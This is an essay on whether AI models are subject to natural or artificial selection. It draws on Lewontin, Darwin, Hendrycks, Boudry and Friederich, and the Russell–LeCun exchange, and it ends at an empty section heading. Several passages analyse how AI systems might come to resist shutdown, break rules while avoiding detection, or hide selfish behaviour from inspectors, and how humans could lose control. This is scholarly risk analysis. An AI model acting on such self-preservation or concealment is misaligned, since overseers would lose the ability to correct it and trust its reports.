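# Natural selection and human choice in the spread of AI models

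## What is copied, what selection requires, and what a survival drive is

An AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that developers produce through training. Anyone who copies the file has copied the model. Companies run many copies of a successful model at once, build later models from earlier ones, and withdraw models that cost too much or please too few people, so some models spread while others disappear. Writers on AI disagree over whether this is natural selection, is closer to breeding dogs and wheat, or is not usefully described as either.

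The disagreement matters mainly because of an argument about survival. Many people expect that a sufficiently intelligent machine would resist being switched off, much as an animal resists being killed. A common answer to them goes like this:

1. Animals have survival drives because natural selection acted on populations that reproduced themselves, and the animals that worked to stay alive left more offspring.
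2. AI systems have no such history.
3. So a main route to survival drives is missing in AI systems.

The best-known statement of this answer is *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019), a Scientific American opinion piece by the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook. They defined intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge in pursuit of a goal, and argued that it does not supply the goal. Evolution gave animals intelligence and goals together, which is why people find it hard to imagine one without the other. AI systems "did not pass through the crucible of natural selection", so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

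Zador and LeCun supported this with a comparison across species. Orangutans are clever and mostly solitary, and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for rank. The comparison shows that intelligence does not require a wish to dominate, but not that it can exist without a wish to survive, since orangutans and elephants of both sexes avoid danger as other animals do. The article also concludes that an accidental takeover by AI is unlikely, which is a stronger claim than conclusion 3 above. It depends on the further premise that no other route leads to the same behaviour, and at least two are possible: models learn from text by people who want to live, and staying switched on is useful for almost any task.

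The opposite view is nearly as old as Darwinism. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas on mechanisation and evolution, recounts that the future novelist Samuel Butler obtained a copy of *The Origin of Species* soon after he arrived in New Zealand. In June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper, The Press, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the name "Cellarius". Butler proposed that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals and plants. He wrote that watches had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. He predicted that machines would eventually dominate the earth and that humans would be to them what horses and dogs are to humans.

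Butler accepted much of the view that Zador and LeCun would later defend. He thought people would control the reproduction of machines, at least until machines acquired reproductive organs of a kind nobody could yet picture. He also thought machines would feel no ambition, jealousy or greed. They would still gain the upper hand because people, for their own advantage, spend more and more of their lives tending them. On his account, people could lose control to machines that have no survival drive.

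### Instances, versions and lineages

Whether AI models undergo selection depends on what one counts as the individual, since "an AI" can mean an instance, a version or a lineage. An instance is one running copy of a model. A large service runs many instances from the same file of weights, starting more when demand rises and ending some when it falls. A version is one set of weights, usually with a name and a release date. A lineage is a series of versions in which later ones inherit something from earlier ones. They may inherit the weights, if developers continue training from an old file, or the training data, the code, or habits that a new model acquires from an old model's output.

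Philosophers of biology distinguish replicators from interactors. A replicator leaves copies and has features that affect how many copies there are; genes are the standard example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes an interactor as something, such as an organism, that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole in a way that affects how well replicators do. By these definitions, the weights are the replicator and the instance is the interactor.

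The parallel with animals does not extend to death. When an animal dies childless, its own copies of its genes are lost, but a model's file remains after an operator ends an instance, and the next instance starts from exactly the same numbers. A model comes closest to extinction when people delete every copy of the file or decide never to load it again.

### Lewontin's three conditions

The standard test for evolution by natural selection comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin, who reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions in *The Units of Selection* (1970). Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation), different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction), and how much parents contribute to later generations correlates with how much their offspring do (heredity). The population evolves while all three conditions hold.

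Lewontin's own example is a flask of nutrient broth with two strains of bacteria that divide at different speeds. The strains vary in division time, the daughters of a fast cell are fast too, and the fast strain leaves more descendants per hour. There is food for everyone and no struggle, yet the mixture changes. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, worked through a case of this kind. Suppose that every individual splits into two, type A after one day and type B after two. The growth factor λ of a type whose members all split at age *x* days satisfies

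$$1 = 2\lambda^{-x}$$

which gives 2 per day for A and √2 for B. From one individual of each type, ten days produce 1,024 of type A and 32 of type B, so A goes from half the population to 97 per cent of it. Every individual has exactly two offspring. Speed alone does the work, and a developer that releases successors twice as often as its rival could have an advantage of the same form.

AI models can meet the same three conditions. *Evolutionary Pressures*, a page from the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's textbook, illustrates each. Models vary because buyers in different markets want different things. Later models retain traits of earlier ones through learning or direct copying. The more useful a model seems, the more often people copy it. Hendrycks then infers that AI systems will tend to become selfish, but that conclusion requires much more than the three conditions.

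The conditions for natural selection are not restricted to living things. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance and said that inheritance could be cultural as well as genetic. Godfrey-Smith adds that variation need not be random. So selection can still act on a model that engineers change deliberately to improve it, although the engineers' foresight then explains more of the result and selection less.

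Godfrey-Smith also corrects the heredity condition. It is enough for a trait to be heritable, even if the reproductive success that came with it is not. If tall people in one generation have more children than short people, and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller even if height no longer brings anyone more children. This matters for software because a chatbot might spread by being the first free one on the market. Its successors would not have that advantage, but if they inherited its manner of speaking, that manner would still have spread.

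If a disease kills more of type B than of type A and nobody reproduces, the proportions of the two types change. Godfrey-Smith is inclined to call this culling, which is one part of natural selection but not enough on its own. A company that retires one of its two models and builds nothing from the other is culling in this sense.

### Why a million copies of one model do not evolve

Take a population with two types, A and B, where *p* is the share of A, and *a* and *b* are the factors by which A and B multiply in one round of copying. The share of A after that round is

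$$p' = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

Suppose two different models, A and B, start out equally common, and operators double the number of copies of A each month while keeping the number of copies of B constant. A's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3, then 4/5, then 8/9. This is selection among models, and any trait that A has and B lacks becomes more common along with A.

Suppose a company runs a million instances of one model. There is no B, so *p* is 1, and the formula gives 1 whatever the value of *a*. If the company replaces the half million instances whose users complained most with new ones every evening, it still has a million instances with the same weights the next morning. It could do this for a year without altering the model's dispositions, because the complaints reflected the users, the questions and chance, none of which changes the weights. Darwin made the general point about breeders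 when he wrote that "Without variability nothing can be effected" in *Selection by Man* (1868), a chapter of his work on domestication.

Variation can arise in two ways. The company may use the complaints to retrain the weights, which creates a new version, and selection can then act between that version and the old one. Instances may also carry text, such as a memory file or a set of instructions, that differs from one instance to the next and that people or programs pass on. That text can then evolve while the weights stay fixed.

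| Counted as the individual | What a birth is | Whether differences pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | A computer loads the weights once more | Not through the weights, which are identical |
| Version | Developers train or alter a model, starting from an earlier one | Yes, through weights, data, code or imitated behaviour |
| Lineage | One line of versions branches into two | Yes, so far as the branches stay distinct |

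Lewontin allowed for selection at several levels at once, from molecules to whole populations, and gave cases in which selection at one level opposes selection at another. In the fungus *Aspergillus*, a mutant particle in the cell multiplies at the expense of the normal one, but a fungus that contains only the mutant dies. Similarly, a set of instructions might spread quickly from one model instance to another and thereby lead the company to withdraw the version that runs them.

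Heredity is the condition for selection that model lineages may not meet. It requires a new model to resemble its own predecessors more than it resembles other models released around the same time. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine* that companies borrow freely from one another, and that open publication makes this easier. The more they borrow, the more tangled the lines of descent become and the less strongly selection acts on any one of them. The same mixing occurs in biology, where bacteria routinely exchange genes across lineages.

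### Who does the selecting

Lewontin's conditions do not specify why one variant leaves more copies than another. The cause may be drought, a predator or a farmer. Darwin distinguished three kinds of selection by the role of human intention. In methodical selection, a breeder works systematically towards a standard fixed in advance. In unconscious selection, people keep the animals they value most and destroy those they value least, with no thought of changing the breed. In natural selection, no person chooses, and the struggle for existence determines which variants survive and reproduce.

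Unconscious selection is the least familiar of these and probably the most relevant to AI. In *The Origin of Species by means of Natural Selection*, Darwin described a man who keeps pointers. He gets the best dogs he can and breeds from his own best dogs, without planning to change the breed. Over a long enough time, many owners like him change it a great deal. Darwin thought unconscious selection blends gradually into methodical selection, so only the extreme cases are clearly distinct.

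AI development has examples of both. A developer that trains several candidate models and keeps the one that scores best on a fixed set of tests is selecting methodically. Millions of users who each settle on the assistant they like, and whose habits determine which model the company builds on next, are much more like the pointer owners. Both cases are artificial selection, because people decide which variants leave copies, even if they don't foresee every trait they favour. Blind selection, in which no agent with foresight decides, would need something like a program that copies itself between machines without anybody's approval.

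Godfrey-Smith notes that biologists make little use of the distinction between natural and artificial selection, because the same theory covers both. Boudry and Friederich reply that the distinction matters a great deal for predicting which traits will result. Many dog breeds are meek and obedient because people killed the aggressive animals or kept them from breeding. These dogs meet Lewontin's test for evolution by selection, just as wolves do, but their temperament is nearly the opposite of selfish.

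Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI models to domesticated animals, meaning animals whose reproduction humans control. Feral animals have escaped that control. They remark that people decided what to build and release, and that GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself. They also say plainly that domesticated systems can be dangerous. Fighting dogs are domesticated, and AI systems that an army selected for lethality would be too.

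### A drive to survive and a reason to survive

A survival drive, in the sense the no-evolution argument requires, is a tendency to preserve oneself for its own sake, across situations and tasks. Boudry and Friederich similarly define a selfish AI system as one that has continued existence among its unconditional goals, whatever its designers want. A system with instrumental self-preservation, by contrast, avoids shutdown because shutdown would prevent it from completing some other goal.

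The computer scientist Stuart Russell raised this difference with LeCun in a public exchange about the 2019 article, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby may switch it off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. If delivered coffee is worth 1 and the probability of being switched off is *q*, the robot's expected reward is 1 − *q* if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. So for any *q* above zero the best policy is to press the button, even though the robot has no ancestors and nobody gave it a survival instinct.

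LeCun and Zador both objected, in effect, that pressing the button would carry a penalty. If that penalty is *c*, the robot presses only when *q* is greater than *c*. Zador was thinking of people retaliating. LeCun was thinking of penalties that any competent designer would write into the objective, and he compared leaving them out to building a car without brakes. Russell answered that designers do set wrong objectives, and gave the example of Facebook, LeCun's employer, which had maximised clicks and then had to stop. The arithmetic supports Russell's narrow point that self-preservation can arise without an evolutionary history. It does not show how often real designers will set *c* too low.

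LeCun also claimed that instrumental self-preservation is weaker than the hardwired drive that evolution produces, and that it ends with the task, so one can turn the robot off once the coffee has arrived. The second claim holds only for tasks that end. Elliot Olds, another participant in the exchange, had given the example of a system told to make as much money as possible on the stock market. Shutting down such a system would, at any point, keep it from making more. LeCun replied that only a very stupid designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.

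A single episode in which a model resists shutdown is therefore not enough to tell whether the cause is instrumental self-preservation or a survival drive. To tell them apart, one would have to change the task so that it is already finished, or so that shutdown would help complete it. The model should then stop resisting if its self-preservation was only instrumental, and keep resisting if it has a survival drive.

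Public discussion often treats a survival drive and instrumental self-preservation as the same thing. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) examines a remark by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton about a chatbot that faced shutdown in a test: "They want to survive like we do." Researchers had told that chatbot to pursue its assigned goal at all costs. Hinton's remark describes a drive, but when the magazine asked whether he thought the model had a survival instinct, he described instrumental self-preservation, explaining that an intelligent agent forms subgoals to achieve something else.

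### Three questions in one premise

The statement that AI systems "have no such history" is true in some senses and doubtful in others. Instances of a single model do not meet Lewontin's conditions, but versions can, and in that sense some AI systems already have a history of selection. A separate question is who does the selecting. Boudry takes this into account when he restates the no-evolution argument in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)*, where he argues that we should not expect survival instincts unless people let AI systems evolve through blind natural selection. This version of the argument is compatible with the discovery that models vary, inherit and spread at different rates, but it depends on people keeping control of the copying.

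Something can meet the conditions for natural selection without having a survival drive. Lewontin described test-tube experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues in which strands of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, multiplied with the help of an enzyme. In the presence of a substance that hinders copying, ordinary strands doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0. At those rates, the ratio of mutant to ordinary strands would grow about 40,000-fold in an hour, as long as the ingredients lasted. Nobody picked out the resistant strands, and they had no drive to survive. Selection produces a survival drive only in things complex enough to have drives, and only where having one leads to more copies.

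Even if people select AI models, a tendency to avoid shutdown could still spread, depending on which traits they reward and which other traits come with those. People bred both the meek dogs and the fighting dogs, and the pointer owners Darwin described changed their breed without meaning to.

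## Whether competition between developers amounts to natural selection

People choose which AI models to copy, usually while competing with other people. A company that would prefer a slower, more transparent model may buy a faster one because its rivals already use it. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that such competition leaves people with little real control over which models spread. He also argues that natural selection already operates on AI and will tend to produce selfish systems. In *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to Hendrycks published in *Philosophical Studies*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection but deny that selfishness follows.

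### From Lewontin's conditions to selfish systems

Hendrycks starts from the premises that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. His conclusion is about the whole population of systems, so one careful developer cannot make it false. If some companies build altruistic systems and others build less altruistic ones that perform better, the less altruistic ones will spread.

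In "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans", Dan Hendrycks first checks whether AI meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. He expects variation because he thinks there will be many AI agents rather than a single dominant one, and because a group of differing models usually gives more accurate answers than one model. Heredity, which he calls retention, persists even when developers train a model from scratch, because they reuse the architectures, data sets and training environments that worked before.

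For differential reproduction, Hendrycks lists traits that could lead people to copy one model more than another. One is usefulness, though a model that only seems useful might spread just as well, for instance by telling people what they expect to hear. Another is being hard to remove. An owner is more likely to turn off an AI system that is easy to remove than one built into daily operations.

This shows only that some selection occurs. To show that selection could dominate, Hendrycks describes how people might gradually lose control of it. A company first gives routine tasks to AI agents and checks their work. After months without needing to correct it, the company stops checking to save money. It then gives the agents vaguer goals, along with the bank accounts and the authority over other agents that they need to pursue them. Companies that hold back lose business to those that don't.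 Eventually AI agents design their own successors, and people have less influence over what the next generation is like. Generations also become much shorter, so selection acts over more of them in the same period.

He sees the beginning of this in the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. In the 2010s AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules, and its decisions are much harder to explain. Language models acquire abilities that their developers didn't plan or expect. At each step developers gave up some transparency for performance. This is good evidence that competition can erode a property people value for safety, but it is no evidence that the systems became more selfish, since a model can be impossible to interpret and still do what its owner asks.

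Part of the argument that competition favors selfish AI agents is that they have more options. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can, and sometimes something more profitable. If it judges the risks correctly, it will earn more, and other companies will copy it. Hendrycks expects deception, power-seeking and self-preservation to spread in much the same way.

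He calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, regardless of intent. One of his examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that drives an infected ant to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. Another is a program that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless, even if the program has no concept of a human. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, similarly defines selfish traits as those that expand AI's influence at the expense of humans.

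A system can be selfish in this sense without having a survival drive. Hendrycks himself notes in an appendix that an agent may spread its information more effectively by giving its resources to offspring, or by sacrificing itself for others that resemble it, than by preserving itself.

### Kinship, reciprocity and control of copying

Natural selection also produced vampire bats that feed hungry neighbours and worker bees that die defending the hive. Hendrycks therefore has to explain why AI systems would not evolve the same generosity towards people.

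One source of altruism is kinship. A gene for helping relatives can spread because relatives often carry the same gene. The biologist W. D. Hamilton's condition for this is

$$rb > c$$

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the recipient, and *r* is their relatedness. Full siblings have an *r* of 1/2, so help will spread only if it brings the sibling more than twice what it costs the helper. Between an AI system and a human, *r* is close to zero, and almost no costly help could spread by this route. (Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion follows from the correct version.) He points out that humans are much more closely related to cows than to AI, and that we would not want AI systems to treat us as we treat cows.

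Two instances with the same weights have a relatedness (*r*) of 1, so kin selection could make AI systems generous to one another and indifferent to people. It should also lead an instance to accept its own shutdown whenever the benefit to other copies of the same weights outweighs the loss to itself. Such selection would favour protecting the lineage over preserving each instance, as it does in worker bees.

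Another source of altruism is reciprocity, in which individuals help those who may later help them, or help to gain a good reputation. Hendrycks thinks AI systems would reciprocate only as long as people had something the systems needed. He notes that humans rarely cooperate with ravens because ravens have little to offer us. He also doubts that group selection, in which groups of cooperators outcompete other groups, would favor altruism toward people. He argues that groups made up only of AI systems would eventually do better than mixed ones, and that cooperation inside a group often goes with hostility to outsiders, as it does among chimpanzees.

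He also does not trust advanced AI to become moral by reasoning. That would require moral truths that reasoning can discover and that are good for humans, and the AI systems would have to act on them.

This list seems to omit selection by people. Dogs became friendly to people without being our close kin because people decided which dogs would breed. As long as people also decide which models to copy, they have something to offer that ravens do not, because a friendly model gets more copies even if it needs nothing else from anyone. Hendrycks's pessimism about reciprocity therefore depends largely on his claim that people will lose control over copying.

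### The distinction Hendrycks sets aside

In an appendix, Hendrycks responds to the objection that selection by people is artificial selection, which can favour whatever traits people like. He argues that a manager who formally controls which model a company uses may still have to choose the most competitive one. He thinks one can easily interpret such a choice as natural selection, and that on this view nearly all industrial AI development proceeds that way. If one developer selects against selfishness, its model may become less competitive, and others will keep building selfish ones. People may also come to depend on a system so heavily that they can no longer select against it, just as it is too late to shut down the internet and design a more secure one. Finally, he appeals to Godfrey-Smith's point that biologists have little use for the distinction between natural and artificial selection.

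Boudry and Friederich object that the meaning of "natural selection" changes during Hendrycks's argument. To show that natural selection applies to AI, Hendrycks uses Lewontin's minimal definition, which covers dog breeding. To show that natural selection produces selfishness, he cites lions that kill other males' cubs and cuckoos that trick other birds into raising their young. Nobody bred these animals, so they are evidence about blind selection, and we can't assume that selection by people would have the same result.

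This objection succeeds against the argument from animals. It does not affect the argument about the agent that only has to avoid getting caught, because in that case a company deliberately chooses the agent and profits from it. Answering that argument requires looking at what companies would actually reward.

The disagreement is also partly about the word "selfish". Boudry and Friederich note that one could describe cocker spaniel genes as using floppy ears to manipulate breeders into making more copies of them. They consider this technically correct but pointless, since the breeders' taste explains the ears. Hendrycks counts a charming chatbot as selfish if people grow so attached to it that they would be outraged at its deletion. Boudry and Friederich's narrower definition also requires the chatbot to pursue its own survival unconditionally. A successful chatbot could easily meet Hendrycks's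 definition without meeting this narrower one, and only the narrower one has much to do with a survival drive.

### Darwinian spaces

Boudry and Friederich propose asking how Darwinian a process is, rather than whether it is Darwinian. They take the idea from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith, who placed evolving populations in spaces he called Darwinian. Each dimension of such a space is a feature that populations can have to varying degrees, and the clearest examples of natural selection lie together in one region. Other cases are marginal. Computer viruses, for example, differ in how well they spread, but people write them and most never mutate. Empires grow at one another's expense but have no clear offspring.

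AI development is a long way from the clearest examples on several dimensions:

| Dimension | Clear cases in nature | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of copying | High, with occasional mutations | Exact for a copied file, much looser for a successor trained from scratch |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large, because developers redesign whole systems |
| Transfer between lineages | Little; parents pass traits to offspring | Extensive, through publication and imitation |
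| Success due to own features | High | Mixed; a supplier's market power also matters |
| Foresight of the selector | None | Considerable in each choice, much less for the total |

Copying accuracy is a good example of how the spread of AI models differs from biological evolution. Boudry and Friederich cite a mutation rate for complex cells of at most one per ten billion base pairs copied. At that rate, a cell copying a genome of three billion base pairs would make a new error at most about once in three copyings. A computer normally copies a file of model weights without error, so useful variation has to come from somewhere else. At present it comes from developers, who choose the data and the training objective, although nobody chooses the billions of individual numbers that training produces. Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks does not say what he expects the main source of variation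 to be.

The web browser, Hendrycks's own example of evolution outside biology, is also a marginal case of natural selection. Microsoft prevented users from removing Internet Explorer and made some websites depend on it, so the browser's early success was partly due to Microsoft's monopoly. After Internet Explorer lost to Google's Chrome, Microsoft kept its line of browsers going by replacing it with Edge, which is built on the same underlying code as Chrome.

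Selection can be harmful even when it is a marginal case on these dimensions. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics even though they exchange genes, and companies that borrow from one another could spread a harmful trait through the whole industry. Boudry and Friederich therefore give most weight to foresight. People can use it both when they design variants and when they choose among them, and Boudry and Friederich think the choice matters more, as it did with dogs.

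Hendrycks has a mathematical argument for applying Darwinian theory to cases like this. He cites the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next and contains no reference to genes. If *z* is the amount of the trait that a model has and *w* is the number of its successors, then

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

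where a bar denotes an average and Δ*z* inside the last term is the difference between a model and its successors. The covariance term is the effect of selection. It is positive when models with more of the trait have more successors. The other term is the effect of changes made in passing from model to successor, including deliberate redesign.

Suppose one model flatters its users in 20 per cent of conversations and another does so in 60 per cent. Developers build one successor from the first model and three from the second. If successors behaved exactly like their predecessors, average flattery would rise from 40 to 50 per cent. But if developers also train each successor to flatter users 15 percentage points less often than its predecessor, the average falls from 40 to 35 per cent, even though selection favours flattery.

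The equation therefore applies to AI, but it only divides a change into two parts, so it applies whether selection is strong or weak. Hendrycks says that once Lewontin's conditions hold, the remaining question is how intense the selection is. He expects it to be intense if AI systems adapt quickly, vary widely and face strong competition. It also matters how strongly developers push the other way. Neither paper estimates this or provides the kind of formal model that the economist Tyler Cowen has asked people who warn about AI to produce.

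### Choices that add up to something nobody chose

Markets are the hardest case for both sides. Every purchase is deliberate, so selection by a market isn't blind like selection by a drought, but nobody decides what all the purchases add up to. Boudry and Friederich grant that companies can together produce an outcome none of them intended.

Hendrycks gives the example of military commanders who believe they have a 10 per cent chance of losing control of autonomous weapons, but are certain to lose the war if they hold the weapons back while the enemy does not. They may well take the risk. If both sides reason this way and the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one side loses control is 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent. Neither side wanted this, and an agreement could have prevented it.

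The example shows that deliberate choices can lead to disaster, but it involves no selection among AI systems. Two governments each made one decision, and no variant left more successors than another. Selection would occur if the governments faced the decision repeatedly and each round of weapons was developed from the most successful weapons of the previous round.

Even then, the result isn't necessarily one that people dislike. Darwin's pointer owners did not coordinate, but each of them wanted good pointers and together they got them. In Hendrycks's example of overfishing, every fisher wants to catch fish and none wants the stock to collapse, but it collapses anyway. The outcomes differ because a breeder is left with any bad pointer he breeds, whereas most of the damage from one boat's extra catch falls on the other boats.

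If this is right, market selection should work against traits that visibly harm the buyer and may favour traits that help the buyer but harm someone else. Customers will leave an assistant that pursues its own projects instead of following instructions, but they may value an agent that quietly breaks the law on their behalf. It is less clear how selection affects traits that harm buyers without their noticing, and contributors to the journal PNAS disagreed in 2026 about whether human selection can favour them.

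The agent that only has to avoid getting caught now looks less certain to win. Suppose that breaking a rule brings its owner a gain *g*, and that the authorities detect the offence with probability *d* and impose a fine *F*. Breaking the rule pays when

$$g > dF$$

If breaking the law gains $1 million and carries a 1 in 20 chance of detection, the fine has to exceed $20 million before the law-abiding agent is the better purchase. Hendrycks has this condition in mind when he describes agents that risk getting caught only if the fines do not exceed the profits. Regulators can therefore change which agent is fitter, but they must raise the fine or search harder for offences as these become more difficult to detect.

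A tendency to resist shutdown would usually be a drawback for the buyer. In a popular summary of his paper with Friederich, Boudry extends the point to rival states. A government might want killer robots, but not robots that kill their makers for getting in the way. He is right about what governments want, but commanders who accept a 10 per cent chance of losing control do not want to lose it either. This preference protects a government only if it can tell which systems are dangerous and can manage without them.

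Hendrycks's example of a system that is hard to remove is still partly persuasive. Companies often keep old software because replacing it would be expensive, and suppliers have good commercial reasons to make their products difficult to leave. Market selection could easily favour AI systems that are hard to remove. But this difficulty may come entirely from contracts, file formats and staff habits, without the model itself having any tendency to resist removal.

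Shutting down one instance of a model leaves its weights intact. In a market, a lineage disappears when customers switch to something else, so competition selects for avoiding replacement rather than avoiding shutdown. A model can avoid replacement simply by being good at what customers use it for.

### Aviation and nuclear energy

Boudry and Friederich support their optimism with two examples of dangerous technologies that became safer under competition. Airlines compete hard for passengers, and flying has become much safer. They credit better knowledge of physics, better engineering methods, regulation and passengers' demand for safety. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Their second example is nuclear energy, where they say early predictions that competition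 between providers would erode safety standards proved wrong. They report that nuclear energy now causes very few deaths per unit of energy compared with other sources, even counting accidents and waste.

Hendrycks also cites aviation, but as a model for how governments should regulate AI. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration must approve a new aircraft design before it enters service, and he reports that deaths in commercial aviation fell by 95 per cent over 20 years. Neither side therefore has an example of competition producing safety by itself. Nuclear energy is an even weaker example. In his summary of his paper with Friederich, Boudry says the main reason for ever stricter nuclear safety is public fear of radiation, which is a political pressure rather than a preference of people buying electricity.

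Boudry and Friederich consider two ways AI might differ from technologies such as nuclear power. It has many more uses, so regulators cannot concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as the loss of coolant in a reactor. Even the engineers who build it do not fully understand how it works. Boudry and Friederich reply that these differences make AI harder to keep safe but do not give selfish systems any advantage. Breeders before modern genetics did not understand inheritance either. Their experiments sometimes went wrong, as when varieties of potato turned poisonous, but they were still selecting for the traits they wanted.

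The comparison with potatoes is fair but limited, because a breeder finds out fairly soon that a potato is poisonous. Plane crashes are similarly obvious, and they kill the airline's own customers, so passengers have both the information and the motive to avoid unsafe airlines. Boudry and Friederich say that competition made cars safer, while Hendrycks describes how Volkswagen installed software that reduced emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road. Both accounts can be true, because car buyers have more reason to worry about crashes, which hurt them, than about exhaust fumes, which they can't see and which mostly hurt other people.

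AI systems might also respond to tests more flexibly than a car can. Hendrycks imagines a population in which a few systems can hide their selfish behaviour from inspectors. People turn off the systems they catch, so the ones that hide successfully become more common. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument may be circular, because a system must already be selfish to have any selfishness to hide. This objection is only partly fair, since selection always begins with variants that already exist. Their stronger objection is to ask why selfishness would then increase over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it at any stage. Hendrycks shows that this could happen if inspection were poor enough, but does not estimate how poor it would have to be.

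Hendrycks notes that aviation regulations "are written in blood", meaning that regulators learned from accidents. That method works if each accident is small enough that people can still improve the next design. Aviation's record is encouraging for AI failures of that size, but it gives no guidance for a failure that ended human control, because no one would be able to apply the lesson.

### The company as the unit of selection

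Hendrycks often moves between competition among AI systems and competition among the businesses that use them. For example, his prediction that companies relying on AI will outperform companies relying on people is about competition among companies. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey has asked whether selection might turn out to act on the human and the AI together, rather than on either alone.

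The unit that reproduces has changed before in evolution. Genes joined into chromosomes, and single cells into many-celled organisms, until parts that had once reproduced independently could reproduce only together. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) summarises an article in which Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg suggest that growing dependence between humans and AI could lead to a similar merger.

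According to Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, the combination of human and AI must vary, reproduce and pass on its traits for natural selection to act on it. He describes three possible routes. AI systems might persist for a long time and shape human life without reproducing, they might form reproducing lineages that enter partnerships with people, or parents might pass AI systems on to their children. He places current language models on the first route and calls their condition "persistence without descent". Developers retrain and update the models, and improvements accumulate, but he regards this as closer to the inheritance of acquired characteristics than to Darwinian evolution. This puts him closer to Boudry and Friederich than to Hendrycks, who holds that similarity between successive versions is enough.

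Rainey uses companies as an example of how the condition might come to hold. Companies vary and compete, but they don't ordinarily reproduce. Franchise chains come closest, since their owners copy the same routines into each new branch. If a company's routines, accumulated knowledge and staff training methods were all contained in a portable AI system, someone could install the system elsewhere and recruit new people to work with it, creating a descendant company that resembled its parent. Market competition could then favour the combinations of business and AI that produced the most faithful descendants. Rainey expects such companies to hire, train and keep people according to how well they complied with the system's routines.

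People might not be in charge of the combination. Complex cells arose when two microbes merged. One gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up essential but subordinate, like the mitochondrion, even though they created AI. Butler similarly predicted in 1863 that people would come to serve machines that had no ambitions of their own. The AI in such a company would not need a drive to survive, because the company's success would keep it running.

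Rainey acknowledges that the analysis is speculative and reports no company that reproduces in this way. In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Schönfeldt also finds it unclear how humans and replicating AI lineages could become subject to such a process. The idea still reveals a gap in the debate over domestication. Boudry and Friederich ask whether people control the reproduction of AI systems. If selection acted on whole companies, people inside each company could approve every copy of an AI system and still have little influence over which kind of company spread.

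### AI systems that reproduce without supervision

Boudry and Friederich treat domestication as a matter of degree. House cats, for example, are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. Blind selection could begin if AI systems went feral, competed for computing time and money, and produced copies that varied. In that case, Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks, many generations of competition would probably produce systems that tried to preserve themselves and resisted being switched off.

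The computer scientist Pedro Domingos imagined an army trying to breed the perfect soldier. It builds a robot factory inside a walled jungle and lets millions of robots fight for control of it. The winners use the factory to make more robots like themselves. The army controls the wall, but the selection is still blind because the army does not choose which robots reproduce.

The exchange changed the minds of both Boudry and Friederich. In the popular summary of their joint work, Boudry writes that he now takes evolutionary scenarios more seriously. Friederich has become less worried about evolution producing selfish AI, though he still worries about other routes to catastrophe.

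Boudry and Friederich still disagree with Hendrycks about what would happen if humans lost control of AI. They doubt that highly intelligent systems would submit to blind selection, because such systems could plan their own successors, perhaps far more competently than humans have ever directed their own evolution. Hendrycks expects that if AI systems can edit their own values, those that value anything besides spreading will lose ground to those that value only spreading, until no other value is left. A single system without rivals could perhaps avoid this by planning. Many competing systems would be in the same position as competing companies, since each could design its successors carefully and still have no control over which kind became common.

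## Whether human selection can favour traits that humans do not want

Even if people keep control over which AI systems are copied, they could end up with systems they would not knowingly have chosen, because an unwanted trait may accompany one they reward or because their tests may not reveal it. In *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS in April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warn that people could lose control of AI even while they are breeding it. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels founded an AI laboratory in Brussels, and Szathmáry is a theoretical biologist known for his work on major transitions in evolution. Boudry answered them in a PNAS commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*, and the journal published the three researchers' reply in July.

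### Breeders and ecosystems

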